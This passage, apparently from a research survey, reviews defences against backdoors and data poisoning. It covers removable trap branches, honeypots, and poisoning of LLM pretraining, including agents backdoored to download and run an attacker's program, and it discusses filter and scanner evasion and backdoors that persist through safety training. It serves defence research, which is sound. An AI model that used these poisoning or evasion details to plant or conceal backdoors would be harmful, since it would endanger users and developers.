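where a share $p_A$ of the standard bell curve lies below $z_A$ and a share $p_B$ below $z_B$. For $\sigma=1$, $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and 100 poisoned images, the limit is 0.13. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a 3×3 black-and-white patch on a mid-grey colour image has a size of 2.6, about 20 times too large, even though noise this strong would drown out most pictures. On two-class handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi put the largest certificate that Weber and colleagues reported at two pixels, measured over all 13,007 training images together. The guarantee also covers only the trigger pattern. It promises the same prediction as training without the pattern but with the attacker's wrong labels still in place, so an attacker who only flips labels is outside its scope.

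## Can an extra branch absorb the backdoor and then be discarded?

Loss-based filters such as anti-backdoor learning rely on networks learning triggers faster than real objects. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, calls such differences in learning a central inspiration for defences that act during training. Removable branches exploit the same difference. A branch with only a few layers can learn a patch quickly but will do badly on real objects, so it may absorb the backdoor and leave the rest of the network clean.

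Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested whether a small branch learns the trigger first. They added a two-layer shortcut from the input to the final classifier of WRN-16-1, a small residual network, and averaged the two branches' predictions to get the network's prediction. In the first few passes over poisoned CIFAR-10 data, under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch.

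Before training, the error signals reaching the shortcut and the main branch were almost equal. Within six passes, the signal from poisoned images was over 20 times as strong in the shortcut as in the main branch for BadNets, and over 1,000 times as strong for SIG, a clean-label attack. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

But the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two-branch network with only the usual classification loss, the backdoors still worked 90.8% of the time on average. Adding a branch is therefore not enough, and the training procedure also has to keep the backdoor in that branch.

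### Trapping and Removing

Their method, Trapping and Removing, builds the shortcut from the design of the main network. Each time the main network halves the image's resolution, the shortcut gets one convolutional block, with a simple attention step that highlights part of the image. That makes two blocks for WRN-16-1 and three for ResNet-18. Both branches feed the same final classifier, which gives class probabilities $P_o$ for the main branch and $P_h$ for the shortcut. During training, the network's prediction is

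$$P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h,\qquad w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h},\qquad w_h=\frac{E_h}{E_o+E_h},$$

where $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies of the two predictions. The less certain branch gets more weight. If the main branch has an entropy of 1.5 and the shortcut 0.1, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06.

The shortcut also learns some easy clean images in the first pass. If its confident predictions then counted most, the main branch would get little training on those images, and the network would lose what it had learned about them when the defender deleted the shortcut.

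For a poisoned image, the same weights can lead the main branch to learn the backdoor. Suppose an image of a frog has the trigger and the label "aeroplane", and the shortcut gives "aeroplane" a probability of 98% while the main branch gives it 20%. The combined probability is only about 25%, so the loss is 1.39. Raising the shortcut's probability to 100% would hardly change the loss. It can fall much further only if the main branch also learns to predict "aeroplane" when the trigger is present.

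After the first pass, Zhu and colleagues therefore add four losses:

- The feature loss makes the two branches' features for the same image less similar.
- The prediction loss pushes their class probabilities apart.
- The memory loss keeps the shortcut's features close to the average it had for that label in the previous pass, so that it does not lose the trigger again.
- The exclusion loss pushes each branch's features away from the other branch's average for that label.

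The shortcut already predicts "aeroplane" for the poisoned frog, so the prediction loss pushes the main branch towards any other class. Once the main branch is confident in that other class, its entropy falls below the shortcut's and the weight shifts to the shortcut. The combined prediction then matches the attacker's label, so the classification loss no longer pushes the main branch to learn the trigger.

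Clean images, by contrast, still train the main branch. In the BadNets test, the shortcut soon predicted "aeroplane" for every image, and its clean accuracy fell to 10%. It was also more confident than the main branch, so the main branch kept most of the weight and went on learning. The losses barely distinguish a clean aeroplane from the poisoned frog, since the shortcut predicts "aeroplane" for both. The main branch probably still learns aeroplanes because no other class fits them well, whereas the poisoned frog clearly fits "frog".

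After training, the defender deletes the shortcut and deploys an ordinary WRN-16-1, which needs no extra computation. The shortcut is useful only during training, while it and the main branch compete to learn the poison, and keeping it would preserve the backdoor. The deployed architecture doesn't resist poisoning, so anyone who later fine-tunes it on untrusted data needs to add a new branch.

For a poisoned image that Zhu and colleagues examined, the main branch predicted "ship" with near certainty, which was neither the attacker's label nor the correct one. Measured by attack success rate, this is a success for the defence. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often triggered test images get their correct label, so the trigger may still cause errors other than the one the attacker chose.

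### Results and training cost

The table gives percentages averaged over the attacks tested. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was above 90% in every row. ViT-Base started as a clean pretrained network and was fine-tuned on poisoned data, while the other networks started from random weights.

| Data and network | Attacks | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success, defended |
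|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 10 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 0.5 |
| Traffic signs, WRN-16-1 | 7 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 1 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-100, none of five attacks succeeded more than 0.04% of the time. Zhu and colleagues ran ten other defences on ResNet-18, and the lowest attack success rate among them was 1.5%, from a defence with a clean accuracy of only 81.7%.

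Training WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10 took 1,332 seconds with the defence, 27% more than the 1,052 seconds without it. Six competing defences took between 2,159 and 13,691 seconds. These times exclude the search for good settings. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1 on the prediction loss worked, and a higher one let the SIG attack through. On the traffic signs, the defence failed until the weight reached 2, and Zhu and colleagues then had to lower it gradually to 1 to protect clean accuracy. A real defender would need to see the attack success rate to tune the weight this way.

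The weighting rule may matter less than its rationale suggests. Against BadNets, fixed equal weights stopped the attack but reduced clean accuracy to 82.2%, so adapting the weights to each image helps. But when Zhu and colleagues swapped the two weights, giving more to the confident branch, the attack still failed completely and clean accuracy was 88.8%, about a point lower than with the normal rule.

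### When the trigger is not simple

The method assumes that the shortcut learns the trigger more easily than the main branch does. The WaNet and Dynamic attacks make this assumption harder to satisfy. Dynamic gives each image its own trigger, and both attacks also add the trigger to some images that keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone does not determine the label. Zhu and colleagues varied the shortcut on WRN-16-1 and measured attack success rates in per cent.

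| Shortcut | BadNets | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| Two blocks without attention | 0.0 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Two blocks (standard) | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Three blocks | 0.0 | 80.4 | 65.2 |

A shortcut that is too small fails to learn these triggers. One that is too large learns them quickly but becomes so confident that its weight stays low, and the backdoor leaks into the main branch, as in the frog example. The rule for choosing the size also worked on ResNet-18, where WaNet succeeded 1.9% of the time and Dynamic 0.8%, so the good result on WRN-16-1 was not just luck. Still, the range of sizes that work is narrow. All four extra losses are also necessary, since WaNet succeeded more than 80% of the time when any one was missing.

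Another reason clean-label attacks are difficult is that the trigger has to compete with the object in the image, such as an aeroplane, which also predicts the label. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) judges most training-time defences largely ineffective against these attacks, but Trapping and Removing held four of them to at most 0.7% success on ResNet-18. It relied on the memory loss, without which the SIG attack succeeded 80.9% of the time on WRN-16-1.

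The defence is less well tested against rare poison. The main experiments poisoned 10% of the data, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the lowest rate tested was 1%. At 1%, the defence still stopped BadNets and Blend, but clean accuracy fell because the shortcut absorbed more natural features along with the weaker trigger. It is not known whether the shortcut would still learn the trigger first with only 25 poisoned images.

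The shortcut can also absorb simple features that are useful. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the defence lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.4%. Under attack, accuracy on aeroplanes, the target class, fell from 90.8% to 84.4%, while most other classes changed by less than two points. Results for rare traffic signs ranged from a gain of ten points to a loss of seven. These datasets may favour the method, because a deep network can recognise most of their classes in several ways. If a class depended on one simple cue, such as a coloured mark, the training losses would push the main branch away from it just as they do from a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies here too, because the training data may contain nothing that distinguishes such a cue from a trigger.

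### Attacks designed against the shortcut

Zhu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. In each, the attacker trains a substitute model and adjusts the poisoned images to violate one of the defence's assumptions. The attacker then releases the data and has no influence on the victim's training.

| What the attacker tries to do | Success before the defence (%) | Success with the defence (%) |
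|---|---|---|
| Keep predictions on poisoned images uncertain | 99.99 | 0 |
| Stop the shortcut from learning the trigger | 99.84 | 0.01 |
| Make poisoned features resemble clean ones | 80.84 | 1.90 |

The figures look excellent, but the experiment doesn't include an undefended network trained on the same data. The success rates before the defence appear to come from the attacker's own model, which was trained together with the triggers. Zhu and colleagues themselves conclude that these triggers transfer poorly to a network with new random weights, so an undefended network might not have learned the backdoor either. The WaNet results suggest that a more promising attack would use a trigger too complex for the shortcut to learn but still learnable by the main branch.

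### Replacing the end of the network

*Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022), an older method, puts the trap at the end of the network instead of beside it. It splits WRN-16-1 into a long stem and a small, three-layer classification head, and attaches a second head that reconstructs the input image from the stem's features. The reconstruction task forces the stem to preserve the image's content, so a picture of a car with a trigger still produces the features of a car. The link from trigger to label therefore forms mainly in the classification head. The defender discards both heads and trains a new classification head on trusted images.

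Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.9%. Without the reconstruction task, an attack with an invisible pattern still succeeded almost every time after the head had been replaced. The results again depended on the size of the trap. With a one-layer head, the four attacks in that test succeeded at least 96% of the time. With five layers, the attacks mostly failed, but clean accuracy dropped to about 74% for three of them, because the trusted set was too small to train a head that large.

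Trapping and Removing needs no trusted images, whereas Wang and colleagues used 2,500 for Trap and Replace. It also loses less accuracy when there is no attack. Trap and Replace lowered accuracy on clean data from 89.8% to 83.9%. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a third use of a learned backdoor, identifying the poisoned examples so they can be removed from the training data.

### Honeypots for fine-tuned language classifiers

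In 2023, two groups applied the idea to language models that users fine-tune for tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, attached a small honeypot classifier to the first layer of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The lowest layers represent words and phrases, while higher layers represent the meaning of a sentence. The honeypot can therefore recognise a nonsense word such as "bb" but has trouble judging whether a review is positive.

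The honeypot trains alone for one pass. After that, the main classifier ignores any example for which

$$\frac{\text{honeypot's loss on the example}}{\text{main classifier's recent average loss}}<0.1.$$

If the main classifier's average loss is 0.5, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.04 and drops out, while a clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2 and stays.

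Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, used a product of experts, which multiplies the predictions of a shallow "trigger-only" model and the main model:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\beta\log b).$$

Here $p$ is the main model's prediction, $b$ is the shallow model's, and $\beta$ sets the shallow model's influence. If the shallow model assigns the attacker's label a probability of 99% and the main model is undecided between two classes, the product with $\beta=1$ also gives that label 99%. The loss is then close to zero, so the main model learns almost nothing from that example. The entropy weights of Zhu and colleagues have the opposite effect in this case, so their method needs further losses. Liu and colleagues add a correction for wrong labels and deploy only the main model.

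The table shows attack success rates on film reviews, in per cent. The syntactic trigger rewrites a sentence to fit a fixed grammatical pattern. The last row is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained on clean data.

| Model | Word | Sentence | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 6.6 | 7.7 | 22.9 |
| Product of experts with label correction | 6.1 | 12.6 | 23.0 |
| Clean training data | 11.2 | 21.9 | 25.2 |

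Undefended models gave the attacker's label at least 95% of the time. Little of the syntactic backdoor may remain under either defence, although its trigger seems to get past both. Even a model never trained on the trigger gave the attacker's label to a quarter of the rewritten reviews, because with only two classes, ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. The comparison is only rough, since the two groups' models and triggers differ.

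Tang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make the trigger harder for the honeypot to learn. They used fewer poisoned reviews, left half of them with correct labels and showed only parts of the trigger in training. These changes raised the attack success rate to at most 24.9%. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2024) argues that a single shallow model can be too weak for a mixture of triggers, such as odd words combined with a writing style, so it uses several shallow models.

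Choosing settings without knowing the attack is a problem here too. When Tang and colleagues lowered the honeypot's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05, the word trigger succeeded 34.6% of the time. As a partial solution, Liu and colleagues tune the defence by treating training examples as probable poison if the shallow model is very confident on them and the main model is not.

Fine-tuning makes the separation easier. Zhu and colleagues found that images with the BadNets patch formed a fairly separate group in the representations of a pretrained ResNet-18, but were mixed with clean images in those of a ResNet-18 with random weights. A network trained from scratch has to learn the task and the trigger at the same time, and its early layers are not yet specialised.

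Pretraining can also reverse the order in which a model learns the task and the backdoor. Tang and colleagues found that a pretrained language model as a whole learns the task first, because it already represents the meaning of sentences. Anti-backdoor learning, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as poisoned, therefore worked badly. At most 15.6% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, and the attacks still succeeded at least 67% of the time. In these models, only a classifier confined to the lower layers learns the trigger first.

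## What do these findings mean for large language models?

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected mainly from the web. A person reading without a break would need roughly 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens, a modest amount for a model with 13 billion weights. The developer then post-trains the model on a much smaller, curated set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

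Several of the defences described so far don't transfer easily to large language models. Spectral signatures needs a second full training run and partition voting needs many separate models, but even one pretraining run is very expensive. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, but a language model has no list of classes. The attacker may want gibberish, harmful advice or a command that an AI agent runs on the user's computer, and the defender doesn't know which output to look for. Developers also have little choice of architecture, because nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives.

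### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 72 models.

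The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by the perplexity of the model's output,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of token $t_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

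The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

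Manoj and Blum's theory predicts something similar, since the number of poisoned examples in their result does not grow with the amount of clean data. A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

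The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The pretrained models also were not post-trained, and post-training might have removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

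### A test with more harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included post-training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to post-train each model as an agent that writes computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

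One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that can appear in the user's own request. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after all post-training, for a single attempt and for at least one success in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
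|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

All three models were trained on the same poisoned data, and the larger ones learned more from it. But the results varied a lot between runs. For the mid-sized model and the file path, the rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24% to 84%.

Hu and colleagues' attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents, so that number is not always enough. This does not contradict the finding of Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was more complex, the agents went through post-training, and the documents were much shorter. The reported rates imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 documents contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text.

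The runs with more documents also did not settle whether the required number of documents stays constant. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded within 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Larger models were trained on more clean text, as in the study by Souly and colleagues. A constant threshold would not produce this pattern, but each figure comes from a single run, and the differences between seeds are large enough to explain the pattern.

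The abstract of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that the attack reached a success rate of about 92% and survived at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, but these figures are for different triggers. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, and on 0.07% of single attempts.

### Does scale protect a model?

Neither study gives developers reason to expect that a larger model or dataset will protect them. A larger dataset draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to put poisoned text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining dataset, and examines text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper shows that such text can get through realistic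 web crawling. Anthropic considers access to the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents.

The share of poisoned data matters more when the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed

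$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the training loss were smooth and training reached a well-defined optimum. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. In their models, $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed during training. Both constants also increased with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ makes the damage shrink faster as poison becomes rarer, so larger models could suffer more at high poisoning rates and less at very low ones.

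### Mixtures of experts and state-space models

Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both pretrained dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest language models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. A backdoor could form in an expert that the router rarely uses for ordinary text. It would then be hard to notice in normal use, but perhaps easy to prune, like the inactive neurons that fine-pruning removes.

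*BadMoE* (2025) presents an attack that uses such neglected experts, and *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) examines routing in backdoored models. The attack does not show that mixture-of-experts models are unusually vulnerable, just as *BadRes* does not show this for skip connections. Showing it would require comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model pretrained on the same poisoned text.

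State-space language models such as Mamba keep a running summary of the text they have read. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, using versions of the same size trained on the same text. The study does not show which design learns backdoors more easily, because the "poisoning" takes place in the prompt, after training, but its matched comparison is close to the experiment a developer would want. Pythia also scored near the bottom of the benchmark, so an attack could not lower its accuracy much, and the study added a stronger transformer for comparison.

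There is no good evidence yet for choosing one of these architectures over another to resist poisoned training data. The results for image networks don't help much, because the ranking of state-space models and transformers changed with the dataset and the trigger.

### Gradient routing

Developers could also change how an existing architecture learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed this into selective gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a small part of the network that the developer later deletes. In the paper's first experiment, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units in each layer. The training rule depends on how the developer has labelled the text.

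| Label | During prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to remove | The whole network is active | Only the removable part |
| Other subjects | The removable part is off | Only the rest |
| Uncertain | The whole network is active | All |

Once training on labelled examples has concentrated the subject in the removable part of the model, unlabelled text on the same subject also mostly changes that part. The method should therefore tolerate labelling mistakes better than a filter, which can't limit the effect of any text it misses.

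Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts, which they call leakage, was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

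In a second test, they removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, this model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The model needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

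Shilov and colleagues contrast the falling leakage with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. But they did not test selective gradient masking against poisoning, and it is unclear whether the method would work for an unknown backdoor, because a defender would have no labelled examples, whereas they could label most of the Spanish text. The removable shortcuts and honeypots for smaller classifiers do not need labelled examples because they rely on triggers being easy to learn. A developer could instead train the removable part on all text from untrusted sources, but deleting that part would also remove any useful knowledge learned from those sources.

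### Filtering the text

A filter for pretraining data has to catch nearly all poisoned documents, because removing 95% of 5,000 still leaves 250. Stricter filters discard more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data.

Poisoned text can look harmless. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, ordinary-looking prose worked far better as poison than sample conversations did, so a filter for suspicious conversations would miss the more dangerous kind of poison.

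Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, but filters can fail on them too. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested three published content filters on 2,000 poisoned dialogues. Two filters based on word rules rejected none, and Qwen3Guard, a language model that judges whether replies are safe, rejected 0.4% to 0.6%. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also argues that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

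*GradSentry* (2026) examines how each example would change the model's weights, rather than what the text says. It caught every poisoned example in four datasets, even when the attacker knew the method and added ordinary content to hide the poison. But the attacker did not disguise the malicious web address in the outputs, and that address produces the unusual weight changes. The tests also used a poisoning rate of 10%. The method sets its cut-off between two separate groups of examples, and at a rate of 0.00016% the poisoned group might be too small to detect. Calculating the weight changes for a whole pretraining dataset could also take about as much computation as training the model.

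### Searching the weights and activations

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a defender with access to the model's weights can search for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners don't help because the backdoor is learned behaviour rather than malicious code.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for triggers. According to The Hacker News (2026), a real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random. The second sign would not reveal Souly and colleagues' backdoor, because its trigger makes the output more random.

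AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. Unlike ICLScan, an earlier method, it does not require knowing what the attacker wants the model to do.

The scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed strings. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned text, so the model had learned a general pattern. Finding one path that fits the pattern would still expose the backdoor, but a trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole conversation could be much harder to recover.

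Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the current year being 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour, searched for a change in the model's internal activations that produces it, and then interpreted that change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) aims more modestly to find prompts similar to the trigger, even if none of them activates the backdoor. For a version of Llama-2 whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment first. This would give a human investigator a good idea of what to test next, although Llama-2 dates from 2023 and this trigger is unusually easy to describe.

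A probe is a small classifier meant to detect from a model's activations when a backdoor is active. Researchers who test a probe on a backdoor they planted know what the backdoor does, but a user who downloads a model does not know whether it has a backdoor or what the backdoor would do. An attacker who controls training can in theory plant a backdoor that no practical test detects.

### Further training

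In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that later safety training did not remove them. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. They also note that the backdoors did not come from pretraining data, so it remained unclear whether an attacker who can only publish text on the web could plant a backdoor that survives safety training.

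Hu and colleagues have since shown that this is possible, at least for models with up to 4 billion weights. The largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger over 32 attempts was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate averaged only 30.2% before any post-training, probably because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the danger. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, with average scores of 58.5% for the poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one.

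More pretraining on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found in the language-switching test when they continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The speed depended on how the poison had been distributed during training, but three set-ups were too few to find a rule.

Some newer methods train against backdoors without knowing the trigger. In *P2P* (2025), the defender plants harmless triggers that steer the model towards safe outputs and reduce its reliance on the attacker's trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also uses defensive poisoning to neutralise backdoors in instruction-following models. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can use to repair the model or screen inputs. All three predate Hu and colleagues' pretrained agents, which would be a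 harder test because the backdoor has already survived three stages of post-training.

Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The agent can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These checks work whatever the trigger is, but they protect only against harmful actions, so they would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.
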